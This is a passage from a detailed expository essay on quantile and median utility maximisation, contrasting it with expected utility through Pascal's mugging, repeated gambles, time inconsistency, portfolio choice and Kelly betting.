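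*Median Expectation & Robust Utility* suggested that an agent could refuse by maximising her median utility, since an unlikely event barely moves the median however much is at stake. Two posts on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, took up the idea. Houshalter (2015), in *Against Expected Utility*, argued that averages are the right guide only for someone who makes endless bets, so that her good and bad luck cancel out. With a finite number of bets, she should want whatever does best in most possible cases, which Houshalter took to be the median. Armstrong (2015), in *Median utility rather than mean?*, added that the median can rank prospects that have no average. One example is the Cauchy distribution, which looks like a bell curve but has tails too heavy for an average to exist.

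Some of this carries over to τ = 0.99. A 99th-percentile maximiser also refuses the mugger, as long as she thinks he has less than a 1% chance of delivering. She can also rank the Cauchy distribution, because it has a 99th percentile. In its standard form, this is about 31.8.

However, a 1% cut-off rules out much more than the mugger's offer. In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, one charity saves a single person for certain, a second has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people, and a third has a 0.1% chance of saving 10,000. The second and third both save ten people on average. A 99th-percentile maximiser prefers the second charity to the first but values the third at zero, even if it could save everyone on Earth. A 0.1% chance is far higher than the chance that the mugger keeps his promise, and doctors and engineers routinely take precautions against risks of that size. Prospect C is an even clearer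 case, since the agent turns down a 0.9% chance of a billion dollars to avoid losing one dollar.

She also pays far too much for prizes whose probability is just above the 1% cut-off. *Median Expectation & Robust Utility* describes another coin-tossing game with an infinite average payout. The pot starts at $1 and triples with each head, and the player takes it at the first tail. A median maximiser would pay up to $3 to play, which seems sensible. A 99th-percentile maximiser would pay any price below $729, because she has a 1 in 64 chance of winning at least that much. If she pays $700, she has a 63 in 64 chance of losing at least $457.

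Houshalter's main argument for the median is also an argument against the 99th percentile. He objects that maximising the average leads an agent to sacrifice most of the possible cases for a few very unlikely ones, and someone who takes B instead of A gives up 98% of the cases for the other 2%. Even for the median, the argument is weaker than it sounds. In the discussion below Armstrong's post, Houshalter claimed that maximising the median gives a better outcome at least half the time, which is true when the median maximiser's choice is a sure amount but can fail when both options are uncertain. Suppose one prospect pays 1 with probability 51% and otherwise −10, and an independent one pays 2 with probability 49% and otherwise 0. The first has the higher median, but it turns out better only when it pays 1 and the other pays 0, which happens 26% of the time.

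Armstrong also reassured readers that a prospect's median is never more than one standard deviation from its average, so the two rules can't differ too much. But a 99th percentile can be almost ten standard deviations above the average. For example, a 1% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing has an average of 1, a standard deviation of 9.95 and a 99th-percentile value of 100.

### Disasters, and when effort stops mattering

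Critics of the median mostly objected that it doesn't reflect how bad the worst outcomes are. In the discussion of *Median utility rather than mean?*, the commenter Lumifer imagined a policy with three possible outcomes: you get one pony, you get two ponies, or the whole universe is turned into paperclips. If the three are equally likely, the median outcome is one pony and the 99th-percentile outcome is two ponies. Another commenter, AlexMennen, described a button that kills you with probability 49% and otherwise gives you $5. A median maximiser would press it, and a 99th-percentile maximiser would press it even if the chance of death were 99%.

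AlexMennen argued that the median maximiser is right to refuse the mugger but does so for the wrong reason, because she would also refuse any precaution against an unlikely disaster, such as wearing a seat belt. A commenter called Irgy remarked that a median maximiser might not pay a dollar to stop a mugger from shooting her mother if she couldn't see the gun. The objection is stronger against a 99th-percentile maximiser, who wouldn't pay even if she could see the gun, as long as there was a 1% chance that the mugger was bluffing. She ignores rewards that are less than 1% likely, but she can also ignore a threat that is 98% likely to come true.

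Armstrong accepted that the median leads to bad decisions in isolated problems. He argued, however, that people face many decisions, and that a median maximiser who plans for all of them together, including whether to wear a seat belt, behaves much more sensibly. That defence doesn't help someone who chooses only once. The day after his first post, he published *Mean of quantiles* (2015), which proposed averaging over several quantiles instead of relying on one.

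In 2021 the debate resumed in a dispute about how much to stake on repeated bets. Demski (2021), in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*, objected to every rule that maximises a fixed quantile. Maximising the median is implausible because it allows a 49% chance of extreme failure. Maximising the 2nd percentile instead would take likely disasters into account. But if a task has an unavoidable 10% chance of failing as badly as possible, every option has the same 2nd percentile, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them and stops optimising.

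Both objections apply to the 99th percentile. The first is stronger there, since the agent tolerates a 99% chance of disaster instead of 49%. The second applies in reverse, when every option has at least a 1% chance of the best possible outcome. Suppose a student thinks there is a 3% chance the examiners will cancel her exam and give everybody full marks. Her 99th-percentile result is full marks whether or not she studies, so she will prefer not to study if it takes any effort. This can happen only where outcomes have a maximum, as exam marks do. Without a maximum, the agent still optimises, but only for cases in which it is already lucky.

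Demski conceded that ignoring extremely improbable outcomes is an interesting trick, because it blocks problems like Pascal's wager and seems oddly plausible when maximising average money leads to ruin. He also thought it would be quite good to maximise all the quantiles at once, though this is not generally possible. An option that does so is at least as good as every other option at every quantile, which is nearly the same as dominating them.

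An agent doesn't need a percentile rule to refuse the mugger. She can maximise expected utility with a utility function that has an upper bound. If the probability is small enough, no promise will then be large enough to persuade her. Houshalter rejected this solution with an example in which utility levels off at around 1,000 lives saved. If saving 2,000 people is only 0.001% better than saving 1,000, the agent will choose to save 1,000 for certain over a 99% chance of saving 2,000. As a commenter replied, the example shows only that this bound is far too low. With a much higher one, the agent takes the 99% chance and still refuses the mugger.

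Vaniver (2015), in *Vaniver comments on Open thread, Mar. 2*, doubted that replacing the mean with the median would achieve much, and thought people would gain more by improving their probability estimates. He argued that any rule that breaks one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms will give silly answers to some sensible questions. Such answers are easy to find, at least for the 99th percentile.

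### Choosing only once

The best argument against averages, and so the best starting point for defending a percentile rule, is that an average guarantees nothing to someone who chooses once. Someone who takes C gets either $99 or $1 billion, almost certainly $99, and never its average of $9 million. If she could take C a hundred thousand times, her winnings per choice would probably be close to $9 million, which would be an excellent reason to go by the average. But she has only one attempt, so it is natural to ask why she should care about the other 99,999.

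Defenders of expected utility agree that appealing to long-run results isn't enough to justify it. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Expected Utility Maximization*, point out that some choices, such as which career to pursue, can be repeated only a few times, and that repeating a choice doesn't help if all the attempts succeed or fail together. If a drug has a 1% chance of working against a new strain of a disease, and works either for everyone or for no one, a donor could pay for it again and again without saving anybody.

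One reply is that expected utility theory doesn't depend on repeated choices. VincentYu, commenting on *Against Expected Utility*, objected that a utility function merely encodes the choices a rational agent would make, including those she makes only once. Someone who prefers a sure $100 to C can therefore be an expected-utility maximiser, provided she values going from $99 to $1 billion less than about 111 times as much as going from $99 to $100. This answers the charge that the theory forces someone making a single choice to pursue large average payouts, but it doesn't explain why her choices should fit any utility function.

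In *On expected utility, part 2* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a choice between saving one life for certain and a 1% chance of saving 1,000. He thinks the second option is better, even for someone who will never choose again and will probably save nobody, and gives three arguments.

The first argument builds the long shot out of coin tosses. Suppose you are indifferent between saving any number of people for certain and tossing a coin to save twice as many or none. Then saving one person for certain is as good as a half chance of saving two, which is as good as a quarter chance of saving four, and so on. After seven tosses, it is as good as a 1 in 128 chance of saving 128. A 1% chance of saving 1,000 is better than that, because both the probability and the number saved are higher, so it must also be better than saving one person for certain.

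Carlsmith's second argument uses an urn with a hundred numbered balls. At first, drawing ball 1 saves all 1,000 people, and drawing any other ball saves nobody. Suppose ball 2 now saves Bob, one of the 1,000, instead of ball 1. This makes no difference to him or to how good the option is, because the two balls are equally likely to be drawn. The others can be moved in the same way until each ball saves ten people. The option then saves ten people for certain, which is clearly better than saving one, and none of the moves changed how good it is.

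The third argument appeals to what the people in danger would want. If 1,000 people are drowning and the rescuer saves one of them at random, each has a 0.1% chance of survival. The long shot gives each of them a 1% chance, so they all want her to take it. Carlsmith and Balasubramanian note that the argument fails if everyone knows in advance which person the safe option would save, because that person would object, but they doubt that this difference should matter morally.

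A 99th-percentile maximiser agrees with Carlsmith, since a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people is just enough to give that option a value of 1,000. But she would also choose a 1% chance of saving two people over saving one for certain, and his arguments then count against her. Suppose 1,000 people are drowning, and a rescuer can either save 999 of them, leaving one at random to drown, or take a 1% chance of saving them all. The 99th-percentile values are 999 and 1,000, so she takes the 1% chance, which lowers each person's chance of survival from 99.9% to 1%. The urn leads to the same criticism, because spreading the long shot evenly over the hundred balls gives ten certain rescues, and she gave up 999 certain rescues to take it.

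The coin-toss argument is less effective against her. She is willing to toss for twice as many lives, and after six tosses she still values a 1 in 64 chance of saving 64 people at 64. At the seventh toss the chance drops below 1% and the value falls to zero. Carlsmith would call this inconsistent, since her comparison of two prizes changes when both come to depend on the same coin toss. The independence axiom rules out such a change, but she already rejects that axiom. So do some more moderate theories, such as risk-weighted expected utility, which lets an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes.

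Carlsmith admits that lives are an easy case, because they come in separate units and the value of saving one person doesn't plausibly depend on how many others survive. But a person's thousandth dollar may matter less to her than her first, so moving dollars from one ball to another can change how good the gamble is. If she stakes only her own money, there is also no crowd of people whose chances she could compare. So if she gambles only once, she can set aside the arguments from the urn and the drowning crowd, and the case for expected utility rests mainly on independence.

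The coin-toss argument also has an implication Carlsmith doesn't want. If there is always some greater prize worth gambling for on a coin toss, enough tosses will leave you with a tiny chance of a vast prize, as in Pascal's mugging. He calls this a red flag and takes it as a reason to be interested in bounded utility functions.

Even if all of these doubts about averages are sound, they don't support choosing by the 99th percentile. If the problem with C's average is that someone who chooses only once will probably never get it, B's $101 has the same problem, because she has a 98% chance of missing it. Someone who wants to be fairly sure of a good result from a single choice should take A, as the median maximiser does.

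A defender can still appeal to taste. Houshalter argued that how an agent ranks distributions of outcomes is as subjective as how she ranks the outcomes, so perhaps somebody does care only about the best result she has a 1% chance of reaching. A single choice can't show that she is inconsistent. But a taste for long shots wouldn't by itself give her these preferences, because a person with that taste would usually still pay a cent to make a million-dollar loss less likely. She would have to be indifferent to how often and how much she loses. An inventor who can make a hundred cheap attempts and needs only one to work might be, but a single choice between A and B includes no other attempts.

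## Repeated choices: one act at a time or the whole plan

Suppose a 99th-percentile maximiser can take up to 1,000 independent gambles, each with a 2% chance of gaining 1 and a 98% chance of losing 1. How many she accepts depends on whether she applies her rule to each gamble separately or to her total at the end.

### A thousand gambles

If she evaluates each gamble separately, she accepts all of them. Each has a 99th-percentile value of 1, because its 2% chance of winning is above the 1% cut-off, and refusing is worth 0.

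If she wins W times, her total is W − (1,000 − W) = 2W − 1,000. On average she wins 20 times, for a total of −960. The chance of at least 31 wins is 1.26% and of at least 32 is 0.75%, so the 99th-percentile number of wins is 31, which gives a total of −938. To finish ahead she would need more than 500 wins, and the chance of that is far below one in 10⁵⁰⁰. If she had refused every gamble, her total would have been 0, which by her own rule is far better than a 99th percentile of −938.

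Now suppose she decides in advance how many gambles to take and applies the rule once, to the total.

| Gambles accepted | Wins at the 99th percentile | 99th-percentile total | Average total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.96 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.92 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −2.88 |
| 10 | 2 | −6 | −9.6 |
| 100 | 6 | −88 | −96 |
| 1,000 | 31 | −938 | −960 |

She accepts exactly one gamble, because accepting more gives no better result. With two, the chance of winning both is 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, well below 1%, so her 99th-percentile outcome is one win and one loss.

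The two answers differ because a percentile of a sum is generally not the sum of the percentiles. The 99th-percentile values of the separate gambles add up to 1,000, but the 99th-percentile value of their sum is −938. An agent who judges each gamble separately values every one at a lucky result, although luck on one gamble doesn't make luck on the next more likely. The average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, so someone who goes by average winnings refuses each gamble and also refuses the series. De Castro and Galvao (2018), in *Dynamic Quantile Models of Rational Behavior*, give a condition under which the quantiles of two amounts do add. Both amounts must be continuous increasing functions of the same random quantity, so that they rise and fall together. Independent gambles don't meet this condition.

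For a long series there is a useful approximation. If each gamble has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 99th-percentile total of n independent gambles is about

nμ + 2.33σ√n.

With μ at −0.96 and σ at 0.28, the result for 1,000 gambles is −939. The μ term grows in proportion to n and the σ term only with its square root, so the average eventually matters most. Applying a percentile rule to the whole plan therefore seems to avoid the worst choices the rule makes when applied one act at a time.

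### Seat belts and other small risks

In *Median utility rather than mean?*, Armstrong defends the median by describing an agent who considers every policy she could follow and picks the one with the best median outcome. She makes only one choice, so he thinks her violations of the independence axiom no longer matter.

Armstrong tests the idea on seat belts. Suppose that buckling up is a trivial inconvenience, that death is worse than any number of trivial inconveniences, and that every journey without a belt carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a death that the belt would prevent. (He doesn't specify the numbers.) Over 5,000 journeys, an agent who never buckles up has a 39% chance of dying this way. That is less than half, so a median maximiser whose only decision was about seat belts would never wear one.

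But she also decides whether to look before crossing the road, whether to smoke, how close to walk to the edge of a tall building and whether to provoke her co-workers into fights. Suppose she makes 100,000 such choices in her life, each with the same 1 in 10,000 risk. If she took no precautions, she would almost certainly die, so death would be her median outcome. To keep her chance of survival above one half, she can ignore about 6,900 of the risks but must take precautions against the other 93,000. An agent who maximises the average takes precautions against all 100,000. The two agents behave alike 93% of the time, although, as Armstrong says, the median maximiser still accepts an almost 50% chance of death.

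At τ = 0.99 the argument is much weaker. The agent needs only a 1% chance of survival, so she can leave about 46,000 of the risks unguarded, which raises her chance of death to almost 99%. With 40,000 risks instead of 100,000, the median maximiser would guard against about 33,000 and the 99th-percentile maximiser against none.

Armstrong adds that serious and light injuries make the median maximiser even more careful, because they are more likely than death. A commenter replied that she still has no reason to prefer an injury to death once both fall in the worse half of her outcomes. A policy of killing herself after any such injury wouldn't lower her median. The same commenter pointed out that house insurance is worth nothing to her, since losing the house is a bad outcome even with a payout. Whether to buy insurance is an ordinary decision, and making other decisions alongside it doesn't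 obviously solve the problem. A 99th-percentile maximiser has even less use for insurance, because the best 1% of her possible lives normally don't include a fire.

The commenter did find one way a wider view helps. If an agent is very uncertain how well her life will go, even a risk of death below 50% can lower her median outcome a lot. Suppose the value of her life, if she survives, is normally distributed. A 49% chance of death then lowers her median outcome to about the 2nd percentile of the lives in which she survives, a drop of about 2.06 standard deviations, so she will give up a lot to remove the risk. For a 99th-percentile maximiser, the relevant outcome falls only from the 99th percentile of those lives to about the 98th, a drop of about 0.26 standard deviations.

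### When whole plans approach the average

Armstrong's clearest case for the median involves an agent who can take up to n independent deals, each of which costs £q and pays £1 with probability p. The median of her total winnings is always within £1 of the average. Armstrong calculates that, if the deals are favourable, an agent who maximises the median takes nearly all of them, and that over the whole series she makes on average less than £1 less than someone who maximises the average.

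A 99th-percentile maximiser has no such limit on her losses. Suppose that each deal costs 50p and pays £1 with probability 49%, for an average loss of 1p, and that she can take up to 10,000 but must fix the number in advance. A median maximiser gains nothing from any of them. By the formula above, the 99th-percentile total from m deals is about

−0.01m + 2.33 × 0.5 × √m,

in pounds, which is highest at about 3,400 deals. She takes a third of the offers, loses £34 on average, and values the plan at a gain of £34. If she could take a million deals, she would still stop at about 3,400, which is only 0.3% of them, so the share of bad deals that she accepts does shrink as the series grows. However, the less unfavourable each deal is, the more of them she takes and the more she loses in total. If the average loss per deal were a tenth of a penny, the best number would be a hundred times higher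 and the expected loss ten times higher.

These calculations depend on the deals being numerous, independent and similar in size, and on their results adding together. The same commenter objected that Armstrong's argument treats utility as a sum of separate effects, while real decisions interact in more complicated ways. Armstrong denied that he needed this assumption, but conceded that he didn't know whether interactions would help or hurt. A single large stake can outweigh thousands of small ones, and if the same error affects every act, adding more acts doesn't narrow the spread. Stakes that multiply wealth instead of adding to it need a separate calculation.

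Armstrong also suggested counting decisions that the agent merely imagines facing, which would bring the median closer to the average. But the commenter pointed out that the closer the two get, the less reason there is to use the median instead of maximising expected utility directly. Armstrong replied that the two rules still differ over rare and extreme choices such as Pascal's mugging.

Even this advantage depends on the number of muggers. Armstrong accepts that a median maximiser will pay if she meets enough independent muggers, and thinks that she should. If each has a one-in-a-million chance of keeping his promise, and a single kept promise would repay all the wallets, the median maximiser starts paying when she expects to meet about 693,000 muggers. A 99th-percentile maximiser starts at about 10,000, because she needs only a 1% chance that at least one will keep his promise.

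### Why the agent abandons her own plan

Applying the rule to a whole plan also requires the agent to keep to that plan. Suppose she can take the 2% gamble at most twice, and learns the first result before deciding on the second. Her best plan is to accept the first gamble and stop if she wins, which has a 99th-percentile value of 1. Accepting the second after a win would reduce that value to 0, because she would then finish with more than 0 only by winning twice.

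Now suppose that she wins the first gamble. She has 1, and if she applies her rule again at this point, stopping is worth 1 and accepting is worth 2, since she has a 2% chance of winning again. She wants to accept, although she allowed for this win when she made the plan. Economists call it time inconsistency when the plan that is best by a criterion today stops being best by the same criterion later.

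With 1,000 gambles, an agent who keeps replanning can do as badly as one who never planned. Her first plan is to take just one gamble. After that gamble, whatever the result, her best plan for the remaining 999 is again to take just one. If she always takes it at the first opportunity, she accepts all 1,000, and the 99th percentile of her total is again −938.

An expected-utility maximiser doesn't have this problem. Her expected utility today is the probability-weighted average of her expected utilities after each possible result of the first stage. So a plan that is best overall is also best after each result that has a positive probability. This doesn't hold for quantiles. De Castro and Galvao prove that an agent who judges final outcomes by a fixed quantile can prefer Y to X today even though she knows she will find X at least as good as Y tomorrow, whatever she learns.

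### Letting the level change

One solution is to keep the original plan and work out what it requires at each stage. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) shows how to calculate this. A Markov decision process is a standard model of repeated choice. At each stage the agent observes the current state and takes an action, which yields a reward and leads to a new state with known probabilities. Li and colleagues maximise a quantile of the total reward instead of its average, which is the usual aim.

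Their method treats τ as an allowance. An agent with τ = 0.99 can let 99% of cases fall short of the total she is aiming for, and she decides how to divide these failures among the states that might come next. If state i has probability pᵢ and she assigns it the level qᵢ, the levels must satisfy

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + … + pₙqₙ ≤ τ.

She ignores any state with qᵢ = 1. Within this limit, she chooses the levels qᵢ that make the worst result among the other states as good as possible. The result for each state is the immediate reward plus the best qᵢ-quantile of everything that follows. She finds the best plan by working backwards from the last stage and comparing the available actions at each one.

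In the two-gamble case, she loses the first gamble with probability 0.98. Winning the second gamble after that loss only brings her back to 0, so to keep a value of 1 she must ignore the outcomes that follow a loss, which uses 0.98 of her allowance of 0.99. The remaining 0.01 is half the 0.02 probability of a win, so her level after a win can be at most 0.5. She begins as a 99th-percentile maximiser but, if she wins, must then choose at least as cautiously as a median maximiser, who refuses the second gamble.

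Li and colleagues describe the same pattern in general terms. The level summarises how well the agent has done so far. Success lowers it and makes her more conservative, while failure raises it and makes her more aggressive. They apply the method to deciding when to start HIV treatment. The method requires calculating the best value at every level, even if the agent cares about only one, because she may need any of the others later.

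This solves the mathematical problem, but it is awkward for someone who believes in the 99th percentile. After a win, she has to act on a percentile she doesn't otherwise accept, only because of how likely the win was beforehand. Armstrong's agent is in the same position. When a commenter asked whether the agent was supposed to choose her policy before learning anything and then stick to it, Armstrong confirmed that he had meant this all along.

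The plan gives her no protection after a loss. At level 1, Li and colleagues' definition depends only on the best possible total. With 1,000 gambles, she could plan to stop if she wins the first one but accept the other 999 if she loses it. This plan still has a 2% chance of finishing with 1, so the rule ranks it equal to taking a single gamble. But 98% of the time she takes all the gambles and loses about 960 on average. Applying the rule to the whole plan limits her to one gamble only if she fixes the number in advance or breaks such ties cautiously.

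### Looking for a plan that will last

Someone who can't commit herself to a plan might look for a strategy she will never want to abandon. *Portfolio Selection under Median and Quantile Maximization* (He, Jiang and Kou, 2020) investigates whether such a strategy exists for an investor who cares about a quantile of her wealth at a fixed end date. She trades continuously between a safe asset and risky ones, whose average returns and volatilities she knows in advance.

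He and colleagues treat the investor at each moment as a separate player in a game. A strategy is an equilibrium if, at any time and at any level of wealth that it can lead to, she can't raise her quantile by investing differently for a brief period and then returning to the strategy. They consider strategies in which the amount in risky assets is a fixed sum plus a fixed proportion of wealth, where both can vary over time. This covers many common approaches, such as always investing the same share of wealth. Their results depend on the level:

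- For τ below 0.5, the only equilibrium is to invest nothing in risky assets.
- For τ equal to 0.5, the investor sets a floor below her initial wealth and puts everything above it into the portfolio that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. Any such floor gives an equilibrium.
- For τ above 0.5, no equilibrium exists.

The reason is easiest to see for an investor who holds a constant multiple v of her wealth in a single risky asset. Let the asset return b more per year than the safe one, on average, with volatility σ. With s years to go, the τ-quantile of her growth (the logarithm of final wealth over current wealth, leaving out interest) is

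(bv − ½σ²v²)s + zσv√s,

where z is the τ-quantile of the standard normal distribution: 0 for the median and 2.33 for the 99th percentile. As the end date approaches, s shrinks faster than √s, so the second term takes over. A 99th-percentile maximiser then wants as much volatility as she can get.

Suppose that b is 5% and σ is 20%. The best multiple for the median is 1.25, however much time is left. For the 99th percentile, it is about 5 with ten years left, 13 with one year and 42 with one month, and it rises without limit as the end date approaches. Whatever multiple a 99th-percentile maximiser chooses, she will later want to borrow more. A 1st-percentile maximiser will want to invest less as the end date approaches, and wouldn't invest at all unless it were more than 86 years away.

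He and colleagues don't rule out an equilibrium among more complicated strategies. Their model also sets no limit on borrowing, and in practice a lender would eventually refuse to lend the 99th-percentile investor more. Still, the model is standard, and they obtain the same three results for an investor who cares about her wealth on several dates.

For the median, they also compare the equilibrium strategy with committing today to the strategy with the highest median, and with what they call the naive strategy, where you keep re-optimising without realising that you'll change your mind. With the same asset, an initial $100, ten years, no interest and a floor of zero, the equilibrium strategy has a median final wealth of about $137. The committed investor has an even chance of ending with about $466 or with nothing, because she accepts losing everything in the half of cases that don't affect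 her median in order to have more in the half that do. The naive investor takes on more and more risk as the end date approaches, and her median falls towards zero.

Extending their formula for the committed investor to the 99th percentile gives a 1% chance of about $110,000 and a 99% chance of nothing. So even a 99th-percentile maximiser who could commit to a plan in advance would choose one that almost certainly ruins her.

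### Taking the percentile at every stage

De Castro and Galvao avoid time inconsistency by using a recursive model of choice over time. The agent works backwards and takes the τ-quantile at each stage, instead of once over the final total.

They prove that this makes her dynamically consistent. If two plans are the same today, and she will find the first at least as good as the second whatever happens by tomorrow, then she finds it at least as good today. *Dynamic economics with quantile preferences* (de Castro, Galvao and Nunes, 2025) extends the model to situations in which the agent's choice doesn't fully determine the next state.

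At τ = 0.99, this consistency can lead the agent to overpay for an unlikely prize. Suppose a prize of 100 requires two successive wins, each with a 2% chance. After the first win, she has a 2% chance of the prize, so she values her position at 100. Before the first win, she has a 2% chance of reaching a position she values at 100, so she values the whole gamble at 100 too. Her overall chance of the prize is 0.04%, but she would pay any amount below 100 for the gamble. If she took the percentile once, over the final outcome, she would value the gamble at zero.

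| Successive 2% wins needed | Overall chance of the prize | Value, percentile taken once | Value, percentile taken at each stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0.04% | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.0008% | 0 | 100 |
| 5 | about 1 in 310 million | 0 | 100 |

Adding stages therefore brings the rule closer to maximax. The agent counts on any result that she can reach through steps with at least a 1% chance each, however unlikely the whole path is. If every possible step has at least that probability, she is a maximax agent. With a low percentile, adding stages instead pushes the rule towards the worst outcome. The median also has this problem, since an agent who uses it at each stage treats two successive 60% chances as a certainty, though the chance of both is only 36%.

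If the agent learns the result of each of the 1,000 gambles before facing the next, and there is no discounting, then under the recursive rule she accepts them all and values the series at 1,000, the total she would get by winning every time. She makes this plan at the start and never wants to change it. De Castro and Galvao consider dynamic consistency important because it protects the agent from money pumps, series of trades that she accepts one by one and that leave her certainly worse off. But selling her these gambles is nearly as good as a money pump, because the seller has a better than 99% chance of taking at least 938 from her.

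The value of a prospect now also depends on when she learns the outcome. If she commits to several gambles and learns all the results together at the end, there is only one stage, and she takes only one gamble. Or suppose she holds one ticket in a lottery with 10,000 numbers, from 0000 to 9999. If the organiser announces the whole winning number at once, her chance is 0.01% and the ticket is worth nothing to her. If the organiser announces the first two digits and then the last two, she has a 1% chance of matching each pair, and she values the ticket as highly as the prize.

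De Castro and Galvao accept that the timing of news has to matter in their model, as a consequence of separating an agent's attitude to risk from her willingness to move consumption between periods. Some sensitivity to timing may be reasonable, since people often like to know early so that they can plan. It's much harder to justify a change from nothing to the full value of the prize when the odds are the same and the agent has no decisions to make in between.

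In a single choice, the best feature of the 99th percentile is that it ignores outcomes with less than a 1% chance. The recursive rule also loses this feature. If an agent takes the percentile after each toss of a coin, she values a prize that requires thirty heads in a row as if she already had it, even though her chance of winning it is less than one in a billion. De Castro and Galvao assume that utility in each period is bounded and that the agent discounts the future. These assumptions keep her values finite but don't restore the 1% cut-off.

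## Repeated bets that multiply wealth

Most of the gambles so far change the agent's total by a fixed amount. When a bettor stakes a share of her wealth each time, each bet instead multiplies her wealth by some factor. If she judges a whole series of such bets by one percentile of her final wealth, the best stake depends heavily on the number of bets. In a very long series, the best stake is close to the one given by the Kelly rule, whichever percentile she uses.

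### The Kelly rule

In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2017) gave $25 each to 61 people, mostly economics and finance students and young professionals, and let them bet for half an hour on a simulated coin. They told the players that the coin had a 60% chance of landing heads. Players could stake any part of their balance on either side, and a winning bet paid the amount staked.

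Each dollar staked on heads gains 20 cents on average, so a player who wanted the highest average balance, and had no limit on her winnings, would stake everything on every flip. But she would lose everything on the first tails, and she would have a 0.6% chance of surviving ten flips.

In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, proposed a more moderate rule. Suppose a bettor stakes the same fraction f of her wealth on each of n even-money bets. Every win multiplies her wealth by 1 + f and every loss by 1 − f. If she starts with 1 and wins W times, in any order, she ends with

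(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^(n − W).

The Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If p is the chance of winning, the expected change in the logarithm from one bet is

p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

This is highest where p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), which gives f = 2p − 1. For the 60% coin, the Kelly stake is 20% of the player's wealth. A player with $25 first bets $5, then $6 if she won or $4 if she lost.

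Her wealth typically grows by about 2% per flip. A larger stake gives a higher average but slower typical growth, because each loss takes a share of everything she has won so far. If she stakes more than about 39% of her wealth on each flip, it typically shrinks. Even at the Kelly stake, the average is a poor guide to what she can expect. Haghani and Dewey calculate that 300 flips turn $25 into more than $3.2 million on average, but the median result is $10,504.

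Ethier (2004) showed in *The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* that Kelly betting also maximises the median. Ethier had pointed this out in 1988, but only under assumptions about the long run. The result compares the Kelly bettor only with bettors who don't vary their strategy over time, a restriction that He and colleagues mention and that matters a great deal. Breiman showed in 1961 that maximising the expected logarithm is also best in the long run by two other standards, the time needed to reach a goal and the size of the bettor's fortune. The rule isn't especially cautious, however. If the coin landed heads 99% of the time, the Kelly bettor would stake 98% of her wealth. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists maximising the median among the rule's good properties and its extremely large bets in favourable short-term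 situations among the bad ones.

Few of Haghani and Dewey's players bet this way. Eighteen staked their whole balance on a single flip, 41 bet on tails at some point, and 28% lost practically everything. The payout was capped at $250, and 21% of players reached the cap. In simulations, a player who always staked between 10% and 20% of their balance on heads reached it about 95% of the time. When the series is short, a 99th-percentile maximiser has no objection to staking everything or betting on tails, though both look like plain mistakes.

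### The shadow probability

Long works out what share of her wealth a percentile maximiser stakes on each of a fixed number of identical, independent bets, if the share must be the same each time.

1. When she bets on heads, her final wealth rises with the number of heads. The 99th percentile of her wealth is therefore her wealth at the 99th-percentile number of wins. Call that number m. It is the largest number of wins that she has at least a 1% chance of reaching.
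2. Her stake doesn't affect m, so she chooses f to maximise (1 + f)^m × (1 − f)^(n − m).
3. Taking the logarithm and dividing by n gives (m/n) ln(1 + f) + (1 − m/n) ln(1 − f). This is the Kelly formula with m/n in place of p.

So she bets like a Kelly bettor who believes the chance of winning is m/n, which Long calls the shadow probability. For an even-money bet, she stakes a fraction 2m/n − 1 of her wealth. If m/n is below one half, she doesn't bet on that side. The same argument works for any other level τ, with m as the largest number of wins she reaches with probability at least 1 − τ.

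The table gives the results for the 60% coin at τ = 0.99.

| Number of bets, n | 99th-percentile number of wins, m | Shadow probability, m/n | Stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 | 80% |
| 100 | 71 | 0.71 | 42% |
| 1,000 | 636 | 0.636 | 27% |
| 10,000 | 6,114 | 0.611 | 22% |

For large n, the shadow probability is approximately

p + 2.33√(p(1 − p)/n).

The second term measures how lucky she assumes she will be. It shrinks as the series gets longer, but only in proportion to 1/√n.

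For a single bet, she doesn't care which side she takes. Heads has a 60% chance and tails a 40% chance, both well above 1%, so staking everything on either has a 99th-percentile value of 2. She still doesn't care with up to five bets, because the chance of five tails in a row is 1.02%. With six to nine bets, she prefers heads but still stakes everything.

Maximising the median can also lead to a different stake from Kelly in a short series. Over three flips of the coin, the median number of heads is two, so the shadow probability is 2/3 and a median maximiser stakes a third of her wealth instead of the Kelly stake of a fifth. Over ten flips, the median is six heads, exactly 60%, so she stakes a fifth.

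With more than two outcomes, the ranking of the possible results depends on how the bettor bets, so there is no longer a single m. Long divides the possible bets into regions within which the ranking is fixed, and each region has its own shadow probabilities. In one example, three outcomes have chances of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the bettor receives three times whatever she placed on the one that occurs. A Kelly bettor divides her wealth among them in proportion to their chances. Over two rounds, a median maximiser puts half her wealth on each of the two likelier outcomes and nothing on the third. This gives her a median wealth of 2.25 times what she started with, compared with 1.62 times for the Kelly bettor, but also a 19% chance of losing everything.

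### What the larger stake buys

The next table compares the two stakes over ten flips of the 60% coin, for a bettor who starts with 1.

| | Stake 80% | Stake 20% (Kelly) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99th-percentile wealth | 39.7 | 4.1 |
| Median wealth | 0.05 | 1.22 |
| Average wealth | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Chance of ending ahead | 17% | 63% |

The percentile maximiser needs at least eight heads to make a profit. With six, the most likely number, she has lost about 95% of her money, while the Kelly bettor has gained 22%. But she has a 4.6% chance of multiplying her wealth by about 40 or more. Her average wealth is also higher, because each bet is favourable and she bets more. Someone who cared only about average money would prefer her 80% stake to Kelly's, and would prefer a 100% stake to either. The case against her stake therefore depends on giving her likely losses more weight than a comparison of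 average money does.

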